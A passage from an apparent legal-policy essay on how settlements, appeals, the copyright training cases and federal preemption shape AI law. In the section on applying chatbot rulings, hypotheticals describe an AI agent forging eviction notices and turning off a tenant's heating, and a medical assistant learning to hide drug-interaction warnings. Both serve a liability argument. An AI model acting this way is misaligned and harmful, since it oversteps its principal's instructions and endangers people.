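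Organizers could fix much of this by publishing slides and recordings, naming the university's donors as well as the course's, and having teachers from both sides cover the most contested topics. George Mason's 2024 symposium on civil justice came close to that balance, with speakers from the US Chamber of Commerce and from Keller Postman, the plaintiffs' firm that later helped Florida sue OpenAI. If an AI course has more applicants than places, the organizers could fill it by lottery and later compare the opinions of judges who got in with those of judges who didn't. They would need many judges and several years to learn much about the course's effect on votes, but they could soon find out whether it helped judges describe AI systems accurately.

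Online reference pages raise a milder form of the same concern. A company or advocacy group could write a slanted summary of a case it wants judges to cite, and a busy judge might not notice. But Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, and the losing side can correct a page the same day.

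## Settling, appealing and the cost of delay

A judge can't set a precedent if the parties settle first. Marc Galanter, a law professor, reported in 2004 that the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers later estimated that about two-thirds of civil cases in two federal districts settled. Even an appeal often sets no precedent, because federal appeals courts mark more than 80% of their opinions as unpublished, and those generally don't bind later panels.

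Cases that drop out also differ from those that remain, so the resulting precedents give a distorted picture of the underlying disputes.

### Repeat players

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who have many similar cases. A family suing over a death is a one-shotter, and an AI company that expects a hundred such suits is a repeat player. The company hires specialists, learns how particular judges think and writes its terms of service with the next lawsuit in mind. It also has a financial interest in the rule each case will produce, so it settles cases that might set a precedent against it and fights the ones it expects to win. The family usually accepts a settlement, because it will probably never need the rule again. Galanter therefore expected precedents to favor repeat players, even if every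 judge was neutral.

Some recent settlements fit this theory. Snap and TikTok settled with the plaintiff in the Los Angeles social media case before trial, while Meta and Google went to trial and lost a $6 million verdict (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, *Designing Technology Remedies*, 2026). A school district's test case over social media then settled too (Tech Justice Law, *May 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2026). The companies behind Character.AI settled with several families at once. But a company has good reason to keep a bereaved parent away from a jury regardless of the precedent a verdict might set, so these settlements don't prove that anyone was thinking about precedent.

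The theory fits copyright less well, because some of the plaintiffs are repeat players. The New York Times and Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sell licenses to their content, and the rule will affect them for decades. Galanter also thought that one-shotters could gain some of the same advantages by organizing. Law firms that represent many clients in cases over ChatGPT give those clients some of these advantages.

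### Which disputes reach judgment

George Priest and Benjamin Klein offered a different explanation in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, both sides estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning, and they settle unless the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant.

Suppose a family claims $10 million from an AI developer, and each side would spend $1 million on a trial. The family will accept any offer above the award it expects minus its trial costs, and the developer will pay up to the award it expects plus its trial costs. They can agree unless the family's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher than the developer's. That threshold is the total cost of trial ($2 million) divided by the amount at stake ($10 million).

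| Dispute | Family's estimate of its chances | Developer's estimate | Least the family accepts | Most the developer pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | 95% | 88% | $8.5 million | $9.8 million | Settles |
| Weak claim | 12% | 5% | $0.2 million | $1.5 million | Settles cheaply |
| Close claim | 65% | 35% | $5.5 million | $4.5 million | Goes to court |
| Close claim, and a loss would cost the developer another $20 million in other cases | 65% | 35% | $5.5 million | $11.5 million | Settles |
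| Same extra cost, but the developer is confident | 50% | 5% | $4 million | $2.5 million | Goes to court |

The first three rows show that the two sides can disagree widely only in a close case. When a claim is clearly strong or clearly weak, both sides can see it, so their estimates stay similar.

This makes win rates a poor guide to the law. Suppose plaintiffs would win the 30 strongest of 100 disputes, and the parties disagree enough to go to court only over the five disputes on each side of that line. Plaintiffs then win five of the ten judgments, or 50%, though they would have won only 30% of all the disputes. Priest and Klein predicted that win rates would approach 50% as the parties' estimates became more accurate. Eisenberg tested this in 1990 and found that rates varied widely between types of case and were often far from 50%.

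One reason may be that the prediction assumes both sides have the same amount at stake. In the last two rows they don't, because the developer faces similar claims from other people. It will pay more than the family's entire claim to avoid a risky judgment, and it goes to court only when it feels safe, as Galanter's theory predicts. So the clearest examples of a developer's carelessness are among the least likely to produce an opinion that other courts can use.

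A plaintiff can sometimes get both a settlement and a ruling. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), a former government employee who had sued Richard Nixon over his dismissal accepted $142,000, with another $28,000 due if the Supreme Court decided that presidents were not immune from such suits. The Court held that the dispute was still live because the $28,000 depended on its decision. It then ruled for Nixon. Fitzgerald kept the $142,000, and the precedent still protects presidents. A family suing an AI company could offer similar terms, but the company would accept only if it thought it had a good chance of winning on appeal.

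### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The lawsuits over training AI on copyrighted work show several of these choices. Most of these lawsuits depend on fair use, which courts assess by four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled partly for Anthropic on three authors' copyright claims. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains that he found it fair use to train language models on lawfully acquired books, and to buy printed books and scan them. He rejected that defense for millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries and kept in a general-purpose collection.

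Anthropic then faced a trial over damages. Copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. About 482,000 works eventually qualified, so the award could have ranged from about $360 million to more than $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees. By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval in July.

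Anthropic paid to end the part of the case it had lost, and the authors gave up the chance to appeal Alsup's decision on training, which had gone in Anthropic's favor. AI developers can still cite that decision, and the Justice Department has already relied on it to support OpenAI against The New York Times. Objectors have appealed the settlement, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), but their appeal is unlikely to reach fair use because the main question in such an appeal is whether the deal treats the class fairly.

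The authors' lawyers did preserve some important claims. The settlement covers only listed works and past conduct. Authors can still sue over what Anthropic's models write, or over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onward.

### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against 13 authors. He considered Meta's use of their books highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the originals. They therefore "needed to win decisively" on market harm, as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025).

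Chhabria thought they might have done so with evidence of market dilution, meaning sales lost to competing books that people write with the model. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* notes that Alsup had rejected the idea that copyright law recognizes this harm. Chhabria accepted the theory, but the authors had supported it with little more than speculation. According to Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026), Chhabria warned that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

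That warning limited the damage. The case was not a class action, so the ruling binds only the 13 authors. A less careful judge could have written a broad opinion on the same thin record, and later authors would have had to overcome that precedent even with better evidence.

The authors still have a claim over how Meta got the books. They allege that Meta downloaded pirated books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, and uploaded parts of them to other people as it did so.

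### The test for an early appeal

The authors wanted the Ninth Circuit to review part of Chhabria's decision before the rest of the case ended. They used the procedure that Character Technologies had tried, under a statute that lawyers call section 1292(b). The trial judge has to certify that an order meets three conditions:

- It involves a controlling question of law.
- There is substantial ground for a difference of opinion about the answer.
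- An immediate appeal may materially advance the end of the case.

Judges use the procedure sparingly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut (2018) called it a "rare exception" when it refused one drug company's request.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* met the test. Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. After Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw's content, Ross hired a contractor that prepared about 25,000 training memos from Westlaw headnotes, short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge filling in as the trial judge, decided in 2023 that a jury should consider fair use. He postponed the trial two days before it was due to start, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model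 on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. In February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters himself.

Three months later, Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, explained why the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, should review his ruling. Fair use mixes law and fact, but the remaining questions in this case were mostly legal, and a mistake would require reversal. Reasonable judges could disagree, as he himself had reached opposite conclusions from the same precedents. If he was wrong, the parties would not need an expensive trial. He paused the case during the appeal, both because trial costs could ruin Ross and because the public would benefit from an early ruling on AI and copyright.

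In July 2026, Chhabria refused to let the book authors appeal his ruling on downloads from pirate libraries before final judgment. They had not asked to appeal on market dilution, which was sensible given their evidence. *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces his order. He admitted that the downloading question was difficult, but expected a final judgment soon in at least one of his Meta cases, which would let the Ninth Circuit consider all the main issues as "a tidy package".

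A complete record would help the appeals court. But Chhabria has since set the first trial in a related case for 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026), and the Ninth Circuit is unlikely to rule on an appeal from that trial before 2028.

In both cases the party with a favorable ruling opposed an early appeal. Thomson Reuters told the Third Circuit that an appeal was too early (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Tells 3rd Circ. AI Fair Use Appeal Is Too Early*). Meta argued that the question was not novel enough (Weld, 2026, *Meta Fights Authors' Bid For Quick Appeal In AI Training Case*).

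### What the Third Circuit decided

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters's win against Ross in the first federal appeals ruling on fair use in AI training. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* describes the court's reasoning. Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes for essentially the same purpose as Westlaw, to help lawyers find relevant law. It could have trained its system without them, since court opinions are free to copy. It had also harmed the legal research market and a developing market for licensing headnotes as AI training data.

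Copyright owners will often cite the second market, but the argument can be circular. A developer needs a license only if its copying is not fair use, so a lost license fee can't by itself show that the copying was unfair. The circularity mattered less in *Ross* because the use was barely transformative. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* calls it an open question whether lost license fees would count against a highly transformative model.

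The court also limited its decision in a footnote that distinguished Ross's search engine from models that can generate original expression. The ruling binds federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but most of the large generative AI cases are in New York and California, where judges may consider it but don't have to follow it.

*Ross* also shows a limit to Galanter's theory, which is that a repeat player controls only the disputes it is in. No leading AI developer would have chosen this case as the first appeal, because the defendant had copied a competitor's work after being refused a license. But OpenAI and Anthropic weren't parties, so they couldn't settle it. When many companies face the same question, the first ruling may come in the weakest defendant's case.

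### *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its case is still in the trial court. In April 2025, the federal courts combined it with about a dozen others before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he has allowed 56 friend-of-the-court briefs.

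The plaintiffs have used the time to collect evidence. OpenAI first offered them 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, then proposed to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. In January 2026, Stein upheld an order for all 20 million (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Conversations that never quote the Times are relevant because they can show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they lacked this kind of evidence of market harm.

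Waiting has also exposed plaintiffs to unfavorable new rulings. OpenAI told Stein in June that a recent Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, had removed the legal basis for one of the claims brought by four news companies (Clough (2026), in *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*).

| Case | Filed | Progress by late 2026 | Effect on other courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross* | May 2020 | Appeals ruling, with damages still undecided | Binding in the Third Circuit, but distinguishes generative AI |
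| *Kadrey* | July 2023 | Ruling for Meta, with one claim continuing | Persuasive, and based on missing evidence |
| *New York Times* | December 2023 | Awaiting a ruling on fair use | None yet on fair use |
| *Bartz* | August 2024 | Split ruling, then a settlement | Persuasive on both training and piracy |

### Does delay favor the AI industry?

Wilf-Townsend argues that the slow pace of these cases affects their results. The main copyright questions were obvious by late 2022. While courts considered them, companies and investors built an industry that assumed training was legal. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $4 billion to nearly $20 billion between mid-2025 and the end of March 2026. The combined capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 would rank 25th among the world's national economies. A judge could write a plausible opinion either way on the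 legal questions, and few judges will choose the one that could wreck a large part of the economy.

He adds that delay doesn't always help developers. Without a ruling, a hospital that can't predict its liability may decide not to use AI at all.

*Ross* fits Wilf-Townsend's argument even though the AI company lost after more than six years, because nobody depended on Ross by then. It had shut down its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The Third Circuit could rule against it without disturbing any business, and did not address the systems that much of the economy relies on. Ordinary copyright law would also predict the loss, since Ross was building a direct competitor, so the case can't show which explanation is right. It does show that delay favors companies that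 can afford to wait, which often excludes startups.

Stein's decision will be a much better test. On 1 September, the Justice Department told him that the benefits of training language models "far outweigh any competitive harm", and that a ruling for the publishers would hinder American prosperity (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026)). This is the pressure Wilf-Townsend describes. The department could not have made the argument nearly as well in 2023.

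Stein could rule for the Times without shutting down ChatGPT. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that courts have applied to copyright, judges don't have to block an infringing product and can award damages instead. A judge can therefore consider an industry's investments when choosing a remedy, but not when deciding who was right. This only partly weakens Wilf-Townsend's argument, because a judge would know that even the minimum damages for each work could add up to billions of dollars across millions of works.

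Courts can move quickly when a party asks for an injunction. Anthropic got one against the Defense Department within weeks. In *xAI v. Bonta*, which also began with a request for an injunction, the appeals court heard argument less than eleven months after the complaint.

But this faster route is open mainly to people who face harm that money can't repair later. A company challenging a new law can often show such harm, but a family suing over a death usually can't, because the harm has already happened and damages are the normal remedy. Courts are also more willing to grant temporary orders that keep things as they are, and the order Florida wants against OpenAI would change a great deal before the state had proved its case. Injunctions therefore let courts act quickly in some cases, but they don't help most of the people who want to restrain AI companies.

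Wilf-Townsend's argument is most convincing where a loss would threaten the way a whole industry works, as with training data. It is weaker for injury cases, because a company can compensate a family and change a feature without rebuilding its business. Liability cases over AI agents could start out like the injury cases and become more like the training data cases. If thousands of companies rely on agents before an appeals court decides who pays for the agents' mistakes, a judge may hesitate to adopt a rule that makes them too expensive to use.

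He wants lawmakers to rely less on private lawsuits and to consider agency rules, clear safe harbors and independent auditors. He also thinks judges could decide more questions before every fact is available. That advice is dangerous when the answer depends on evidence of market harm, as *Kadrey* shows. It works better for mostly legal questions, such as whether a developer owes any duty to strangers.

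### What plaintiffs can win without a precedent

Settlements can include terms that no court would impose. The Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that a judge may approve a consent decree, an order the parties have agreed to, even if it provides more than the judge could have ordered after a trial. A company that violates such an order can be held in contempt of court. If the parties sign an ordinary private contract instead, usually only they can enforce it, and outsiders may never learn what it requires.

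Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 past remedies to find terms that would suit cases against social media and chatbot companies. They concluded that money alone is unlikely to make products much safer, especially when a company can easily afford to pay. They recommend combining payments with changes to the product, tools for users, and oversight of how the company makes decisions. The examples in the middle column below come from their review, except for the tobacco archive. The last column lists ways a plaintiff might adapt the terms to more capable AI.

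| Term | Earlier example | Possible use with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a product's use | JUUL capped purchases of its e-cigarettes to prevent resale to minors | Limits on what an agent may do without a person's approval |
| Safer default settings | Epic Games turned off voice and text chat for children | Agents that start without access to payments or passwords |
| Changes to staff pay | Opioid makers stopped rewarding higher sales volume | No bonuses for releasing a model before safety tests are complete |
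| Independent monitor | Police departments accepted outside teams of experts | A monitor who can inspect models that the developer uses only internally |
| Public archive of documents | Tobacco companies released millions of internal pages | Publication of safety test results and incident reports |

Defaults matter because most people never change them. For the same reason, Chapman and colleagues expect less from tools that users have to find and turn on, but they still want companies to provide such tools. They advise against relying on requests for consent, which people learn to click through, and against making staff training a priority. Training has been a standard part of Federal Trade Commission settlements without producing much structural change.

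Many of their examples show that a company accepted a term, but not whether the term reduced harm. They acknowledge that police monitors have had uneven results and that compliance reports can become a formality. Tech Justice Law, which helped write the report, also has an interest in broad remedies because it represents families suing chatbot companies. The recommendations could still be sound, but a judge would want to hear from the companies how much of a burden each one would be.

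A settlement binds only those who sign it, which is the bigger problem for advanced AI. If one developer agrees to spend three more months testing each model, its competitors can release theirs first. The 1998 tobacco settlement reduced this problem by including the largest cigarette makers and 46 states. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October would need similar agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to get the same effect.

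A settlement can also affect the AI system itself. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The milder *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and copies made from them, but not any model. Anthropic told the court that it had not used those files to train any language model it had released commercially.

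Plaintiffs can obtain internal documents without winning or settling. On 17 September 2026, redacted parts of a court filing by the Times and other news outlets became public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence* reports that the head of ChatGPT had called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* reports that Microsoft had also recorded that people were 83% to 93% less likely to click through to the Times and the Daily News from its Copilot chatbot than from its search engine.

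The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these passages, and Microsoft says its chief executive's testimony is consistent with its defense. Some legal experts told Digiday that the documents weren't enough to decide the case. But publishers can use them now in licensing negotiations, and legislators can quote them, whatever Stein decides.

Safety groups may want the same kind of access to what developers know about their models' dangers. They should ask for it early, because companies normally produce documents under confidentiality orders, and a settlement can end the case before a judge considers making the documents public. Lawyers can ask the court to unseal the most important documents before they settle, or make a public archive a term of the settlement.

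## How rulings are narrowed, overridden or backfire

A published appeals ruling can lose most of its value for the litigator who won it. A later court may decide that it doesn't apply to a newer AI system, a higher court may overrule it, or a legislature may replace it. Occasionally the winners come to regret the ruling because their opponents make better use of it.

### Applying a chatbot ruling to more capable systems

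Suppose a man spends three weeks telling a chatbot how he plans to attack a former coworker. The chatbot company's software flags the conversations, but nobody reads the alerts, and he carries out the attack. The coworker sues the company, and a California appeals court holds that a company offering a chatbot to the public must take reasonable care to protect anyone a user has threatened in its chats, if the company had notice of the threat and could have closed the account.

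A few years later, a landlord asks an AI agent to persuade a tenant to move out. He asks for nothing illegal, but the agent sends her forged eviction notices and turns off her heating through the building's control system, and she is hospitalized with hypothermia. The developer will try to distinguish the chatbot ruling because this user never threatened anyone. It could cite Mukherjee and Chang, who write that recent agents behave partly at random, change as they interact with the user, and adapt to new circumstances. On their account, the user still sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. The tenant can reasonably reply that courts hesitate to hold a company liable for a user's crime because the user is the main wrongdoer, and here no criminal stands between the developer and the victim. A judge should therefore be at least as willing to find a duty as in the chatbot case, but would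 have to extend that holding to do so.

Existing rulings are harder to apply to a system that changes after release. Suppose a clinic buys a medical assistant that runs on its own computers and keeps learning from its staff. The doctors keep dismissing warnings about drug interactions, so after eight months the assistant rarely shows them, and a patient dies. The chatbot ruling depended on notice and control, and this developer had neither. Product liability has a similar gap, because a plaintiff must normally show that the defect existed when the product left the maker. The family would do better to argue that the developer was careless to sell a system that could learn to stop showing its warnings. That argument is sound, but the chatbot ruling adds little to it.

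In the last case, nobody foresaw the harm. Thousands of households use agents from two companies to buy cheap electricity. Without communicating, the agents all choose the same minute to start buying, the surge blacks out a city, and a man on a home ventilator dies. Negligence law requires a developer to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, so the lawyers will argue over how to describe the harm. It sounds foreseeable if described as a blackout caused by automated buyers, but not if described as two companies' agents converging on one minute. A ruling about threats to a known person would not help either side much.

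The wording of an opinion is an early sign of how long it will last, because a later defendant can distinguish the case on any fact the court treated as essential. The California court could have held more broadly that a company must take reasonable care if it has notice of a danger from its system and the power to stop it. The tenant could use that broader holding if the developer was monitoring the agent. But a judge deciding a case about a chatbot has little reason to write so broadly, and some judges narrow their rulings in advance, as the Third Circuit did when it left generative AI out of its ruling in *Ross*. After a ruling, lawyers can check citation databases, which flag every later decision that distinguishes it. If the first few trial judges distinguish it over small differences, the precedent is already weak.

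### *MacPherson v. Buick*

Courts sometimes abandon a rule altogether. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court refused to let an injured coach driver sue the man who had agreed to maintain the coach, because the driver had no contract with him. American courts adopted the same requirement of a contract between the two parties, which lawyers call privity. It protected manufacturers well, since most of them sold through dealers and so had no contract with the buyers.

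In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), New York's highest court made an exception to the rule that a manufacturer was liable for negligence only to its direct buyer. The manufacturer in that case had labeled a jar of poison as dandelion extract. For the next six decades, the court's judges argued about which other products were dangerous enough to qualify. The court included a painter's scaffold and a coffee urn but excluded a flywheel and a steam boiler.

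A wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed and threw him from the car. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company without inspecting it properly. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a manufacturer owes care to the people who will use its product, even without a contract with them, if the product is reasonably certain to endanger them when carelessly made. He thought precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel. The old rule had generally limited a manufacturer's duty to those it had a contract with. Cardozo treated the exceptions to that rule as examples of a broader principle, which left the rule with almost nothing to cover, though he never said he was overruling it.

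If a court rules that an AI company owes no duty to its users' victims, that ruling could be undone in the same way. The warning signs would be exceptions, perhaps for children, for accounts that staff had already flagged, and for agents that act on their own. Exceptions don't always destroy a rule, though, and nobody in 1880 could have known whether New York's rule would survive. The process is also slow. The New York court took 64 years to get from the poison case to the Buick case, and Massachusetts kept the old rule until 1946. Anyone worried about AI systems that may arrive within a few years can't wait for this kind of correction.

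### Federal efforts to displace state AI law

Congress can end a line of cases much faster. In May 1995, a New York trial judge treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts because Prodigy screened them. Less than nine months later, Congress passed Section 230, partly to undo that ruling, and the court in *Zeran* then interpreted the statute broadly. The plaintiff's win against Prodigy thus helped bring about far more protection for online services than they had before. In 2005, after dozens of cities and counties had sued gun makers over shootings, Congress barred most such suits, including ones already in court.

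Federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption, but attempts to do this for AI have so far produced no statute. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that each law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.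 Colorado replaced its AI law before any court ruled on the suits challenging that law.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a state law like Colorado's gives way wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't have the force of law, so the objection is right about this one, though a formal regulation might have more effect. The administration has also used political pressure. A Utah bill that would have required safety plans from frontier developers failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

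Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have done most of the work in Congress. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Trahan's office counted California's AB 2013 among the laws the draft would affect. If Congress passed such a ban before the Ninth Circuit ruled in *xAI v. Bonta*, the court might never decide whether AB 2013 violates the First Amendment.

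The two members then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the targets. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Trahan published an outline of a new version that would displace only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

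Industry groups prefer one set of rules for the whole country. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that conflicting state laws cost small companies the most and may lead some services to leave a state. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both have a point, but the cost to small companies is a weak argument against the state safety laws, because those laws place their heaviest duties on the largest developers.

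### Whether preemption would stop injury suits

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | Likely effect on injury suits |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Regulate AI development, penalize developers for other people's unlawful acts, or burden uses of AI that would be lawful without it | Could end suits over users' crimes |
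| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers in the three areas | Small for developers, large for their auditors |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Apply weaker rules than the federal ones | Probably small, but depends on wording not yet public |

The executive order doesn't affect injury suits because the task force can sue a state over a statute but has nobody to sue over a jury's verdict. *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, a lawyer's opinion article published by Bloomberg Government in January 2026, reached the same conclusion. It called the *Garcia* ruling a "complete game-changer", which is too strong for a trial judge's order in a case that settled.

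Two of the recommendations to Congress in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) conflict. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that states would keep their generally applicable laws but could not penalize developers for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* says the second recommendation covers developer "liability", which suggests damages as well as fines. The Florida State suits fall under both recommendations because they use ordinary negligence law to seek damages from OpenAI for a gunman's crime. If Congress enacted the second recommendation without an exception for negligence, it could end those suits and decide the question of duty for far more capable models too.

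The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, is less of a threat, though its wording leaves room for argument. It would bar states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new duties in the three areas. The section that limits state law doesn't mention injury suits. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that "requirements" in a medical device statute include duties that juries enforce through damages. A memo on the Senate Commerce Committee website similarly warned that an earlier preemption proposal would block wrongful-death cases over driverless cars and medical AI.

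A developer could therefore argue that a verdict against it for failing to publish test results imposes a new requirement. The plaintiff would cite the bill's exception for generally applicable laws that "do not target" AI developers, and should usually win that argument, because negligence law applies to everyone. Most injury claims also concern a product's design, which is outside the three areas. The exception would help plaintiffs less if a court created a special duty for AI developers, such as hiring an outside auditor before every release. Lawyers who ask courts to apply ordinary negligence law therefore run less risk of Congress overriding their wins than lawyers who ask for new AI doctrine.

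Even a clear exception may not protect state-law claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court stopped a suit over a car without an airbag, although the federal statute preserved common-law claims, because a verdict for the plaintiff would have conflicted with regulators' plan to let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. If a federal official approved several ways to secure a frontier model, a developer could make the same argument. In June, 203 state lawmakers warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the three-year ban in court.

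The FRONTIER Act would override court-made liability for organizations that audit AI developers. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors to assess their safety measures. If a model caused a catastrophe, the auditors that had assessed it would be immune from suit unless a plaintiff proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The conduct of an auditor that followed the federal rules would never count as willful misconduct. Some immunity may be necessary, since a single catastrophe would bankrupt any auditor. But this immunity would remove much of the financial penalty for careless work, and a developer could still show a jury the auditor's favorable opinion as evidence that the developer had been careful.

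Congress could also expand liability. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would repeal Section 230, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and so displace most of the case law since *Zeran*. The draft also has a section on fair use in AI training, so the same statute could settle a question that copyright judges have argued about for years.

### Losing a test case, or winning too much

In climate litigation, a win led to later losses. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), states and environmental groups persuaded the Supreme Court that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. Several states also asked federal judges to order power companies to cut their emissions, arguing that the emissions were a public nuisance. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Court refused without dissent, because the Act's coverage of greenhouse gases left no room for federal judges to make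 their own rules about them. The following year, the Ninth Circuit relied on that decision to reject a damages claim by Kivalina, an Alaskan village losing its land to erosion. The nuisance claims against AI companies rest on state law, which is a good reason to keep them there, since Congress displaces state law less easily.

Public Citizen, one of the four nonprofits trying to halt frontier AI development, once won a broader ruling than it needed. To let patients compare pharmacies, its lawyers persuaded the Supreme Court in 1976 to strike down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices. But the Court extended First Amendment protection to commercial speech in general, and businesses have since relied heavily on that protection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), data companies and drug makers used it to defeat Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescription records for marketing.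 The *Central Hudson* test, which Judge Bernal applied to California's training data law, comes from the same line of cases.

A safety group could make a similar mistake. If it proves that a developer ignored its own published safety framework, and the court treats the framework as the measure of reasonable care, the next developer can publish a weak framework, follow it and cite the precedent. The group should ask the court to hold that breaking a framework is evidence of carelessness, but not to decide whether following one is enough to show reasonable care. It could cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry did not supply them.

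Before filing, lawyers can catch some of these problems by writing out the holding they want and then drafting the sentence their most hostile opponent would quote it in. After a win, the clearest sign of trouble is the other side starting to cite the case.

### Can individual disputes produce good AI policy?

Some scholars doubt that courts should develop AI policy case by case, even when no individual ruling is wrong. In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, Solow-Niederman (2024) examined fourteen private suits over generative AI filed in US courts by October 2023. One of her concerns, taken from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, is that a judge who sees a single dispute may write a rule that fits only the peculiarities of that dispute. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the complaint sets a football photograph beside an AI-generated imitation that has an unnaturally bent leg on one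 player and a smeared Getty watermark. The ugliness of the imitation might influence a judge's view of copyright, though it may be legally irrelevant. The watermark matters most to Getty's trademark claim, and none of the other suits included a trademark claim.

Solow-Niederman also worried that early rulings would steer later ones for no good reason. Her example was *Ross*, then undecided. A broad opinion about legal headnotes might have governed models trained on much of the internet, or frightened companies into settling claims it did not cover. The Third Circuit's footnote on generative AI avoided the worst of these effects.

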